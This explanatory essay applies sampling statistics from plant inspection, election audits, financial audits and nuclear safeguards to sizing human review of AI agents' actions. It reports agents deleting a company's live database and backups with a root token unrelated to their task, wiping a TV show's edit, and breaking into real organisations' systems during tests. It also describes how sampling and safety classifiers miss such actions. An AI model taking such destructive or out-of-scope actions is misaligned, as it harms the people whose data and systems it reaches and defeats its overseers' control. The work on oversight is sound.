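When a shipment reaches a port, plant-health inspectors must choose whether to limit the rate of infestation or the number of infested units. They examine part of a consignment of fruit, timber or flowers and release the rest if they find no pests. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (IPPC, 2008) covers the statistics for the International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty under which countries coordinate their defences against plant pests. To detect an infestation of 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, inspectors must examine 950 units in a consignment of 1,000, 2,588 in one of 10,000 and 2,950 in one of 100,000. They must examine almost all of the smallest consignment because 0.1 percent of 1,000 is a single unit.

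The same IPPC table also shows that when the number of infested units is fixed at ten, inspectors have to examine about 26 percent of the consignment whether it contains 1,000 units or 10,000. Ten units are 1 percent of the smaller consignment, which requires a sample of 258, and 0.1 percent of the larger one, which requires 2,588.

The IPPC points out that a constant rate lets in more infested units as consignments get larger, and that an authority can instead set its tolerance as a number of infested units per consignment. A number is sometimes preferable for biological reasons. An authority may accept a few specimens of a pest that is unlikely to establish itself, but it has less reason to accept thousands because the consignment is larger.

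Many authorities have used a simpler rule and inspected a fixed share, often 2 percent. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization, compares this with samples designed to detect an infestation of 0.5 percent:

| Units in the consignment | 2% sample | Chance that it detects the infestation | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 9.5% | 450 |
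| 10,000 | 200 | 63% | 581 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | almost 100% | 596 |

The fixed share gives far too little inspection for small consignments and more than enough for large ones, which is why the IPPC calls the results inconsistent. That criticism applies if an authority wants to limit the rate of infestation. If the target is an absolute number of infested units, NAPPO notes that a fixed share gives the same confidence at every consignment size. A 2 percent sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of 149 infested units, however many healthy ones surround them. It is therefore the right rule for an authority whose critical count is 149, but an authority that picks 2 percent because it is a round number probably did not choose that count deliberately.

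A company that reviews 1 percent of its agents' actions learns much less about a small batch than about a large one. In a batch of a million, it pays $200,000 for 10,000 checks and, if they find nothing bad, can rule out 299 or more bad actions with 95 percent confidence. In a batch of 1,000 with ten bad actions, its ten checks would miss all ten about 90 percent of the time. Rivest criticized laws that require officials to audit 1 percent of precincts, as California's did, for the same reason.

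As a compromise for large consignments, NAPPO suggests that inspectors could use the sample size for a 0.5 percent rate up to about 30,000 units, where that size is roughly 600, and above that either inspect 2 percent or aim to detect a lower rate. Under the constant-rate rule, a consignment of 200,000 units with 0.5 percent infested passes 5 percent of the time, just as a consignment of 2,000 does, but it brings in 1,000 infested units instead of 10. Inspecting 2 percent limits that number, but makes the sample grow in proportion to the consignment again.

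The sample size also depends on whether lots are certified together or separately. NAPPO describes a consignment of two lots, one of 20,000 units and one of 40,000. Inspectors can take 200 units from the first and 400 from the second and reach a verdict on the whole consignment, but if they find a pest in either lot, they have to treat both. Separate verdicts take 600 units from each lot. Similarly, certifying a million actions as a single batch at 0.1 percent takes about 2,990 checks, while certifying them as a hundred separate batches of 10,000 takes about 259,000. The hundred certificates provide more information, because a single certificate could cover one bad batch along with 99 good ones. If the work grows by adding batches of the same size, each with its own certificate, the number of checks grows in proportion to the work.

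Pests also cluster, and so do an agent's mistakes. Clustering does not make bad units harder to find when inspectors pick individual units at random, because the formula above does not depend on where the bad units are. NAPPO takes this position, while the IPPC warns that clustering always makes an infestation harder to find. The IPPC's warning does apply when inspectors pick whole boxes. Reviewers of AI work are similarly tempted to pick whole sessions, because a command is easier to judge in context. If ten bad commands all fall in one session, a reviewer who reads a random 26 percent of the sessions has only a 26 percent chance of finding them, while one who reads a random 26 percent of the commands has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

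### Georgia's full count

Georgia planned to audit its 2020 presidential election by sampling ballots, but the sample would have been so large that officials counted every ballot instead. State rules called for a risk-limiting audit, in which officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until the chance of confirming a wrong winner falls below a set limit, in this case 10 percent. In the machine count, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 0.3 percent of about five million votes. According to *The Georgia Risk-Limiting Audit/Hand Tally* (Carter Center, 2020), VotingWorks, the nonprofit that supplied the audit software, estimated that the sample would need about 1.5 million ballots. The Carter Center, which observed the audit, describes this as 25 percent of the votes, but 1.5 million is 30 percent of five million.

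Drawing the sample would have meant finding individual ballots, such as the 783rd in a stack, with nine days left before the state had to certify the result. Officials judged that counting every ballot would be quicker. Teams in all 159 counties counted 41,881 batches by hand, according to VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), and found Biden ahead by 12,284 votes.

The sample was so large because the margin was narrow, not because there were many ballots. The same ballot included the first round of a special Senate election, and VotingWorks had estimated from opinion polls that auditing that race would take only about 1,900 ballots statewide, because its margin looked much wider.

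The narrow margin is only part of the explanation. Philip Stark, the statistician who invented risk-limiting audits, told Rosenfeld (2020), in *Georgia's Hand Count of 2020 ballots was No Risk-Limiting Audit*, that a different kind of audit would have needed about 2,000 ballots, and he put the figure at 2,500 in The Nation's *Why Georgia's Unscientific Recount 'Horrified' Experts*. The VotingWorks software supported only ballot polling, which records whom each sampled ballot favours. Nearly half the sampled ballots favour the loser even if the machines made no mistakes, so the sample has to be large enough to measure a tiny difference between two large groups. In a ballot-comparison audit, officials check each sampled ballot against the machine's record of it, and any mismatch is an error.

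The formula for sampling without replacement roughly reproduces Stark's figure. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, gave the lead as 14,101 votes, according to a transcript from Rev (2020). Each vote the machine switched from one candidate to the other would change the lead by two, so it would have taken about 7,050 such errors to produce a false winner. With D = 7,050, N = 5 million and 90 percent confidence, the sample is about 1,630 ballots. Stark's figure is somewhat higher, presumably to leave room for a few harmless misreadings. Halving the margin would double the sample in a comparison audit and quadruple it in a polling audit.

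Georgia could not simply switch methods because most of its ballots had gone through precinct scanners. These scanners usually shuffle their records to protect voters' privacy, so officials could not match a record to its ballot. Stark's solution was to scan those ballots again.

Counting everything did not remove all error either. Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, found that the reported totals of Fulton County's hand count left out at least eleven tally sheets containing over 3,900 votes in total. He saw no evidence that the announced winner was wrong, but he did not accept the count as proof that the winner was right, partly because the county had not kept track of its ballots.

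Reviewers of AI work can judge each action good or bad on its own, like the officials in a comparison audit. But they share Georgia's retrieval problem, because a reviewer who jumps to a random command in a log has to work out what the agent was doing at that point, while someone who reads straight through already knows. For ballots, the Carter Center cites Stark's view that a full count becomes easier once the sample reaches 10 to 20 percent of the votes. If the same holds for an agent's log, reading everything is less work than sampling whenever the critical count is below a threshold somewhere between 13 and 28.

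## When a single action is serious enough to require near-full review

An organisation can work out its critical count from the harm that one bad action does and the total loss it could not accept. The total is usually harder to decide, but financial auditors have to decide it for every set of accounts they examine and have developed rules for doing so.

### Materiality in financial audits

Company accounts nearly always contain mistakes, and auditors give an opinion only on whether the accounts are free of material errors. An error is material if it is large enough, alone or together with others, to change the verdict on the accounts as a whole. A $5,000 mistake could be material for a corner shop but hardly for an oil company, so the auditor chooses a materiality figure for each client. The auditor then plans the work around a lower figure, called performance materiality, to leave room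 for undetected errors.

For a sample from a single account, the corresponding limit is the **tolerable misstatement**. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011), New Zealand's version of the international standard, defines this as an amount set by the auditor, who wants adequate assurance that the actual error is no larger. It can equal performance materiality or be lower. Auditors set it partly because errors too small to matter individually can add up to a material one. For a batch of agent actions, the equivalent limit is the **tolerable loss**, T, which is the total harm at which the outcome becomes unacceptable.

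Auditors also choose a confidence level, often well below 95 percent. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed the sampling experts at the four largest accounting firms and two other international ones. The firms' confidence levels ran from 30 to 96 percent for tests of the amounts in an account, and from 60 to 95 percent for tests of a company's controls, such as a rule that a second person approves each payment. The firms usually planned for no failures in a control test and tolerated a failure rate of 5 to 10 percent. At 90 to 95 percent confidence, this takes 22 to 59 clean checks, the same numbers that the formula (1 − p)^n gives.

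A sample at 30 percent confidence would be poor evidence by itself. The firm that allows it does so only when the account carries little risk, the company's controls look sound, and other tests of the figures have worked well. Without that support, the firm requires 95 percent, because its auditors use the sample to provide the assurance that other evidence doesn't. A reviewer of agent actions could also accept lower confidence from a sample, but would need other evidence about the same kind of harm. For example, a good record on coding style is little evidence about the risk that an agent will delete a database.

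All six firms require or encourage auditors to examine individually every item larger than the tolerable misstatement, since an error in one such item could be unacceptable on its own. The standard gives a different reason for examining everything. If the auditor expects a lot of error in the account, a sample is likely to find errors and fail to support a clean verdict.

### From harm to sample size

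Suppose that every bad action does the same amount of harm, h. The critical count is then

D = T/h

rounded up to a whole number. Putting this into the formula for sampling without replacement gives the number of reviews needed at 95 percent confidence:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(h/T))

This is simple arithmetic on a known formula, and no published study of AI review stands behind it. The result is only as good as the estimates of h and T. For the example organisation, with a million actions a year and a tolerable loss of $1 million, the formula gives these sample sizes, along with those for two other confidence levels:

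| Harm from one bad action (h) | Critical count (D) | Reviews at 30% confidence | Reviews at 95% confidence | Reviews at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 360 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| $10,000 | 100 | 3,600 | 29,500 | 45,000 |
| $100,000 | 10 | 35,000 | 259,000 | 369,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 | 300,000 | 950,000 | 990,000 |

If a bad action costs $1,000, the reviewer needs to read 0.3 percent of the year's work, but at $100,000 the share rises to 26 percent. At $20 a check, that review would cost $5.2 million, more than five times the loss the organisation wants to rule out, so the organisation may reject it on cost alone.

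In practice, some mistakes do more harm than others. The cautious choice for h is the largest harm that any one action in the batch could do, because bad actions that together do at least T harm must then number at least T/h. This choice adds a lot of review when few actions are dangerous. If 1 command in 1,000 could delete a database, the reviewer must sample the other 999 as heavily as that one, unless the commands can first be sorted by how much harm they could do.

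When the sample is a small part of the batch, the formula gives a sample size of about 3Nh/T, where Nh is the organisation's total exposure (what it would lose if every action were bad) and T is the tolerable loss. Auditors make the same calculation when they sample an account dollar by dollar, which Christensen and colleagues found to be the dominant statistical method. For an account of $50 million and a tolerable misstatement of $1 million, they need about 150 items at 95 percent confidence and 18 at 30 percent confidence. Most samples at the six firms contained between 10 and 100 items.

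These samples are small because a company cannot overstate an $8,000 invoice by more than $8,000, or all its invoices by more than their total. The damage from an agent's commands has no such limit. If each of a million commands could destroy something worth $100,000, the exposure is $100 billion, which is more than most companies are worth. The tolerable loss is still $1 million, so the ratio of exposure to tolerable loss, which sets the sample size, is 100,000, compared with 50 for the account.

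### At what point sampling becomes full review

The simple formula, 3Nh/T, reaches N when h is a third of T. It would be easy to conclude that the reviewer has to read everything from that point on. In fact the critical count there is three, and the exact calculation gives 63 percent of the batch. The simple formula overshoots because it allows for drawing the same action more than once. The true requirement reaches 95 percent only when h equals T, and it gets there in steps, because bad actions come in whole numbers:

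| Harm from one bad action | Critical count (D) | Share to review |
|---|---|---|
| From a quarter of T to just under a third | 4 | 53% |
| From a third of T to just under half | 3 | 63% |
| From half of T to just under T | 2 | 78% |
| T or more | 1 | 95% |

If the tolerable loss is $1 million, a harm of $400,000 from a single action requires reading 63 percent of the batch. A harm of $999,000 requires reading 78 percent, and a harm of $1 million requires reading 95 percent.

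In practice, an organisation may do better to read everything long before this point. If Stark's threshold of 10 to 20 percent for ballots also holds for agents' logs, the switch to full review comes when one bad action costs about $36,000 to $77,000, which is less than a twelfth of the tolerable loss.

When h exceeds T, the required share stays at 95 percent however large the harm, because the critical count cannot fall below one. A reviewer who reads 95 percent of the actions has a 1 in 20 chance of missing a single bad one, whether it costs $1 million or $1 billion. Hardly anyone would accept the same odds in both cases. The usual 95 percent confidence level is therefore least appropriate when the possible harm is largest. Raising it to 99.9 percent means reading all but 1,000 of the million actions.

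### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

Nuclear inspection is the closest real parallel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. Its inspectors measure a random sample of the containers at a site and compare the contents with the operator's records. Their equivalent of a tolerable loss is a **significant quantity**, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent.

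A significant quantity is the same at a large plant as at a small one, so the sample has to grow in proportion to the number of containers, as it does for any fixed critical count.

A state trying to escape detection would do best to empty as few containers as possible. If each container holds x kg and the inspectors want to detect the loss of M kg, the state has to empty at least M/x of them. In a 1982 safeguards manual, the IAEA (1982) gives the required sample as

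n = N × (1 − β^(x/M))

where β is the accepted chance of missing every emptied container. With x as the harm, M as the tolerable loss and β at 0.05, this is the formula for agent actions. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, start from the same relation and then add smaller samples for more sensitive instruments, which can detect the removal of a little material from many containers.

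One example in the manual has 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each and a goal of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. A diverter would have to empty 75 items, and inspectors have to check 470, or 4 percent. Another example has 360 items with 0.375 kg of plutonium each and a goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg. A diverter would have to empty 22 items, and inspectors have to check 48, or 13 percent. The formula slightly overestimates the required sample, by at most three items in the cases that matter for safeguards, according to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

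The IAEA manual shows that taking material from several kinds of container does not help a diverter escape detection if the inspectors calculate the sample for every kind using the full amount M. If the diverter takes M₁ from the first kind, M₂ from the second and so on, the chance of escaping detection is β^(M₁/M) in the first kind, β^(M₂/M) in the second and so on. The chance of escaping in all of them is the product of these, which is β because the exponents add up to 1. In the manual's example with seven kinds of item, the chance of escaping detection is between 4.3 and 4.9 percent for three different ways of spreading a diversion of 1,500 kg.

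The same result would help an organisation whose agents take several types of action with different harms. It can calculate the sample size for each type using the whole tolerable loss, without dividing that loss among the types, and still have 95 percent confidence about the total loss.

Inspectors do not always measure enough items to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a removal. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues work through an example of a uranium enrichment plant, using invented but representative figures. The plant has 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each holding 60 kg of uranium-235, and inspectors measure 44 of them. If someone takes 59.8 kg from one cylinder, any of the inspectors' instruments will reveal it if they measure that cylinder. The chance that they do is 44 in 500, or 8.8 percent. Raising it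 to 95 percent would take 475 measurements.

One cylinder provides less than the 75 kg that counts as a significant quantity, but the diverter can take the rest from the plant's 700 cylinders of depleted uranium. Inspectors make only 29 measurements on those cylinders, which gives them a 2.6 percent chance of noticing the diversion. Overall, the diverter has an 11.2 percent chance of being detected when taking a significant quantity this way.

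An 11 percent chance of detection is more useful to nuclear inspectors than it sounds. One of their aims is deterrence, and a government may be unwilling to run even that much risk of exposure. Inspectors also have seals, cameras and a running account of the material at each site. An organisation can build its own versions of the seals and cameras, but deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as an agent accidentally deleting a database, because the agent isn't weighing the odds of detection when it makes them.

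Inspectors also have to discover a diversion early enough to respond. The IAEA estimates that converting plutonium metal into weapon components takes seven to ten days, while converting low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months. The agency uses these estimates to decide how quickly it must be able to detect a loss. If a cylinder of low-enriched uranium goes missing, there may still be months to respond.

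### When only the average matters

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), calls a situation **low-stakes** if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to correct errors by collecting new data and retraining the system. Christiano used this definition to study how to give an AI system a good objective without also having to solve the problem of rare disasters.

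He also states the condition as a bound. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, assuming the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the delay before correction, measured as the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can deploy a version trained on the results of a given decision. Over N decisions, the system should do worse than a well-aligned one by no more than a constant multiple of

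ρ × k × √N

The bound on the total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions because the system learns as it makes them. If it makes a hundred times as many decisions, the bound rises only tenfold, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth of what it was.

Suppose that N is a million, k is 100 and the constant is 1. If the worst decision costs $1, the bound is $100,000, a tenth of what the organisation would lose if every decision were as bad as possible. If the worst decision costs $100,000, the bound is $10 billion, which is 10,000 times a tolerable loss of $1 million. Slow correction also makes the bound useless. If k is 1,000, the bound equals the maximum possible loss. The example organisation's agents take 1,000 actions in about nine hours, so with retraining only once a day, the bound for the first year would exceed the most the organisation could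 lose.

The argument for the bound splits the total loss into one piece per decision, each calculated as if all later decisions were good. Standard results in online learning, where a system learns from decisions as it makes them, limit the sum of these pieces to a multiple of √N. Those results apply to convex problems, in which gradual improvement cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Neural network training is not convex, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect a similar limit there. He also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, which he says nobody can compute.

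Random sampling suits low-stakes actions because it is best at measuring averages. It can also limit the harm if the reviewer works throughout the year. Suppose each bad action does $1,000 of harm, the organisation can tolerate a loss of $1 million, and a reviewer checks a random 3 in every 1,000 actions as they happen. If a fault makes the agents take bad actions, the chance that the reviewer picks none of the first 1,000 bad actions is 0.997^1000, or about 5 percent. An organisation that stops the agents at the first bad action the reviewer finds, and repairs the fault, therefore has a 95 percent chance of limiting the loss from that fault to $1 million. This still takes only about 3,000 reviews a year. If the reviewer did them all in December, a fault that began in January could cost many times the tolerable loss before anyone noticed.

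Christiano warns that low stakes do not make a system safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage if people did not understand what the systems were doing, because no one would recognise any of the pieces as harmful. The IAEA calls the nuclear version protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts of material until they add up to a significant quantity. A random sample is normally more likely to catch harm spread over many actions than harm done in one, because there are more bad actions to select. That does not help in Christiano's example, because the reviewer would see nothing wrong with the bad actions in the sample.

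### Actions that nobody can undo

An irreversible action violates the low-stakes condition because it does its full harm before anyone can learn from it. Even correcting the system after every decision would not help, since the first mistake already causes a loss of ρ.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. In founder Jer Crane's account, quoted by PC Gamer, the agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a credential mismatch. It then deleted the data in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. PC Gamer reports that the story ended happily thanks to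 Railway.

One request did all the damage, so the critical count was one. A reviewer checking 3 actions in 1,000 would have had a 0.3 percent chance of reading that request, and reading it the next morning would have been too late to stop it. The harm was also hard to estimate in advance because it depended on what Railway could do afterwards. Without Railway's help, the same request could have done far more harm. The sample size is roughly proportional to h until it approaches the batch size, so an estimate of h that is ten times too low leads to a sample about ten times too small.

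Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an incident in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show, destroying months of work and leaving nothing to broadcast. For a studio with one show, the agent's other good actions would do little to make up for that loss.

### Harms with no tolerable loss

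A company can guess what its database is worth, but a hospital would find it much harder to say how many deaths caused by a medical agent it could tolerate. The conversion from harm to sample size doesn't require harm to be measured in money. Nuclear inspectors use it with kilograms of nuclear material, and a hospital could count patients who receive a slightly wrong dose and decide how many would be unacceptable. But if even one death is unacceptable, D is 1, and the share of actions the hospital has to review equals the confidence it wants.

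Another approach is to set a tolerable chance of disaster instead of a tolerable loss. Suppose the example organisation accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its agents do something catastrophic. With a million actions a year, the chance per action can be no higher than about 1 in a billion. Ruling out a higher rate by sampling would take three billion clean checks, or three thousand years of the agents' work. No sample can support such a claim, so the organisation has to either review every potentially catastrophic action before it takes effect or find another kind of evidence.

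Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study whether an agent that can consult a human mentor before acting can reduce the human work by choosing when to ask. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximise its chance of getting through the whole job without a catastrophe, which is the product of each action's probability of avoiding one. This aim is much stricter than a high average safety per action. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the average action is 99.9 percent safe, but the chance of getting through 10,000 actions without one is about 1 in 22,000.

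Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over between similar situations, so that the safety lost by reusing the mentor's answer from another situation is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. They show that even with this assumption, the agent is in the worst case almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the number of questions grows more slowly than the work, although the mentor could always have avoided one. But if the mentor's way of deciding is also simple enough, in a precise sense, for an algorithm to learn, their algorithm becomes almost as safe as the mentor over the whole job, while the share of actions it asks about falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents that also have to do their work well.

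These results are compatible with the need to read 95 percent of a batch to find one bad action. A random sample makes no use of what the agent has learned, whereas this agent asks about unfamiliar situations and reuses old answers in familiar ones. This approach works only if similar situations are similarly dangerous, which is doubtful for computer commands. A request to delete data in a test environment can look almost identical to one that deletes a company's live database. An agent familiar with the first will ask about the second only if its measure of similarity places the two far apart.

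## Reviewing the most dangerous actions in full and sampling the rest

If the example organisation assumes that any action could do $1 million of harm, and its tolerable loss is $1 million, it has to review 950,000 of its million actions. Most of those actions could never do much damage. Auditors face a similar problem with accounts that contain a few huge items and thousands of small ones, so they check each huge item and sample the rest.

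### How auditors handle large items

Under the PCAOB standard, auditors must examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, gives the example of a company that has bought $2 million of fixed assets. Five purchases make up $1.6 million, and 400 smaller ones make up the remaining $400,000. The auditor examines all five large purchases, then decides whether to sample the other 400 based on how much error they could contain. Having checked 80 percent of the money is not by itself a sufficient reason to skip them.

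A method called **monetary unit sampling** does this sorting automatically. The auditor samples dollars instead of invoices, and each chosen dollar acts as a hook that pulls out the whole invoice it belongs to. For an account of $500,000 with a tolerable misstatement of $15,000, the steps at 95 percent confidence are:

1. Divide the tolerable misstatement by 3, which gives an interval of $5,000.
2. Pick a random starting point between 1 and 5,000, such as 2,000.
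3. Add up the invoices in order, and select the ones that contain the 2,000th dollar, the 7,000th, the 12,000th and so on to the end.
4. Examine the selected invoices. There are 100 of them, or fewer if a large invoice contains more than one of the chosen dollars.

An invoice for $5,000 or more is always selected, because the chosen dollars are $5,000 apart. An invoice for $2,500 has an even chance of selection, and one for $50 has a 1 in 100 chance. The 3 in the first step comes from the rule of three. If $15,000 of the $500,000 is false, then 3 percent of the dollars are false, and 100 randomly chosen dollars would miss all of them slightly less than 5 percent of the time.

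Selecting at regular intervals suited auditors who worked with adding machines, but it can go wrong if the list has a pattern. If false invoices recur every $5,000, the auditor will find either all of them or none. Agents' logs often have patterns, because the same job may run every night. A reviewer can avoid the problem by shuffling the list first or by making a separate random draw for each action.

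### From dollars to possible harm

To apply the method to agents, the reviewer replaces the value of an invoice with h, the most harm an action could do. The interval is T/3, where T is the tolerable loss. The reviewer checks every action whose h is at least T/3, and checks any other action with probability 3h/T.

To see why this gives 95 percent confidence, suppose that the bad actions in a batch could together do at least T of harm. If one of them could do T/3 or more, the reviewer is certain to check it. Otherwise, each bad action escapes with probability 1 − 3h/T, which is never more than e^(−3h/T). With a separate draw for each action, the chance that they all escape is the product of these probabilities. Multiplying them adds up the harms in the exponent, so the product is at most

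e^(−3T/T) = e^(−3) ≈ 5 percent

Suppose 10,000 of the example organisation's million actions could each do $1 million of harm, and none of the other 990,000 could do more than $1,000. The tolerable loss is $1 million. Experts review all 10,000 dangerous actions. At least 1,000 of the remaining actions would have to be bad to do $1 million of harm, so the critical count is 1,000 and the formula for sampling without replacement gives about 2,960 reviews. The total is about 13,000 reviews instead of 950,000, and the cost falls from $19 million to about $259,000.

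There are about 27 dangerous actions a day, few enough for someone to review each one before it takes effect. Reviewing them all takes about four and a half hours of expert time.

Grouping reduces the share of work that people review, but the amount they review still grows at least in proportion to the total as long as the tolerable loss stays at $1 million.

Two groups are often too crude, and monetary unit sampling also works with a whole range of possible harms. This table uses a different mix of a million actions, with the same tolerable loss:

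| Most harm the action could do | Actions | Chance of review | Expected reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| $100,000 | 9,000 | 30% | 2,700 |
| $10,000 | 90,000 | 3% | 2,700 |
| $1,000 | 900,000 | 0.3% | 2,700 |

The reviews total 9,100 and cost $182,000. The lower three rows get the same number of reviews because each has a total exposure of $900 million.

The method also handles bad actions that did less harm than they could have. Auditors call the false share of an invoice's value its **tainting**. With no errors in the sample, the upper limit on the total misstatement is three intervals. The AICPA adds 1.75 intervals for the first error, multiplied by its tainting. In the two-group example, the interval is $333,333. One bad action in the sample that did the full $1,000 of harm raises the upper limit on the loss from $1 million to $1.58 million. If it did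 only $100 of harm, the limit rises to $1.06 million. Both limits exceed the tolerable loss, so an organisation that expects a few errors should choose a shorter interval from the start.

### How many agent actions are dangerous?

The cost depends mostly on the size of the dangerous group. The next table keeps the two levels of harm from the example, $1 million and $1,000, and varies the share of actions in the dangerous group:

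| Share in the dangerous group | Reviews of dangerous actions | Reviews of the rest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,990 | $79,800 |
| 0.8% | 8,000 | 2,970 | $219,400 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2,960 | $259,200 |
| 22% | 220,000 | 2,330 | $4.4 million |

The 0.8 percent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single request to do something outside the model, such as run a command or send a message. Claude judged 0.8 percent of the calls to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. About 80 percent of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

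That result makes 1 percent look realistic, but it may not apply to other kinds of work. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files dozens of times before it does anything permanent. Claude also saw each call in isolation and could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test.

The 22 percent figure comes from *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026). It is the share of tool calls with external effects in 38,452 recorded runs on two public benchmarks, where agents handle customer requests and office tasks. The count includes payments, refunds, deletions and messages, but also creating and updating records, so many of the counted calls are easy to reverse. The figure therefore overestimates the share of irreversible actions, but it suggests that agents serving customers act on the outside world far more often than coding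 agents do.

The share may also be rising. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27 to 65 percent of usage. Most of these tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing quickly. Stein estimated usage from downloads, which do not measure how often agents call a tool.

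The calculation requires losses in dollars, which none of these measurements provide. A sent email is irreversible but usually does little harm, while an hour of faulty pricing on a busy website could be expensive even if an engineer can reverse the change in seconds. An estimate that 1 percent of actions could cost $1 million is probably too high for a coding agent with narrow permissions, but it may be much too low for an agent that can release large payments. An organisation can work out its own figure by listing what its agents have permission to do.

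### When an action is in the wrong group

The saving depends on knowing how much harm each action could do before anyone reviews it. If one catastrophic action is misclassified as one of the 990,000 minor ones, a random sample of 2,960 has about a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

Reviewers can use the sample to check the sorting as well as the actions, since they can notice that an action is in the wrong group even if the agent did nothing wrong. If all 2,960 sampled actions were in the right group, the organisation can rule out 1,000 or more misplaced actions with 95 percent confidence. That limit is still too high, because if there are 999 misplaced actions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is bad, and one is enough to reach the tolerable loss.

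Sorting by type of action is a natural first step. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, gives each type a score for irreversibility. Reading scores 0, writing to a file with saved earlier versions 0.10, deleting something that can be restored 0.70, sending an email 0.80 and permanent deletion 1.00. These are defaults, which organisations are supposed to change where backups or approvals make an action easier to reverse. The scores reflect little of the size of the harm, because permanently deleting a temporary file scores the same as permanently deleting a customer database.

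Sorting by task is less reliable. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine job in a test environment, which almost any reviewer would have put in the low-risk group. A report in the AI Incident Database (2026) describes how the agent searched the code and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the token had root access, the fullest permissions. The possible harm depended on what the agent could reach, which wasn't clear from the task description.

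Anthropic made the same kind of mistake with a whole class of work. It tests its models' hacking skills on fictional companies, and the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Anthropic and its testing partner believed this too, but some of the test machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models broke into real organisations' systems.

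Reviewers would have needed to read about 55,400 randomly chosen runs, or 39 percent of the total, for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those six. Anthropic instead had an AI agent search the full set. In a September 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported that this search had missed a fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from machines that also turned out to be online. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases of similar severity.

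### Enforcing a limit instead of predicting the harm

An organisation can have a model predict which actions are dangerous. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier model allows or blocks each risky-looking action. The classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands in a test, or 89 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Paid testers who saw the same commands blocked 13.6 percent.

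Suppose a classifier misses 11 percent of the 10,000 dangerous actions in the example. About 1,100 of them then go into the low-risk group, and the sample includes only about three of those. The organisation would probably learn that its sorting was unreliable, but not which other dangerous actions were in the low-risk group.

The classifier did somewhat worse on dangerous actions from real work. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version let through 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. A classifier that only sorted actions by possible harm would not have to assess approval, so it might miss fewer. The system's first stage, which is biased towards blocking, missed only 6.6 percent,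 but it also flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Sending 8.5 percent of a million actions to experts would cost $1.7 million a year.

Permissions, spending caps and backups reduce the harm an action can do. If the payment system refuses any transfer above $1,000, the agent can't make a larger one, even if nobody predicted that it would try. The $1,000 figure in the example is therefore much safer as an enforced cap than as an estimate of what agents are likely to do.

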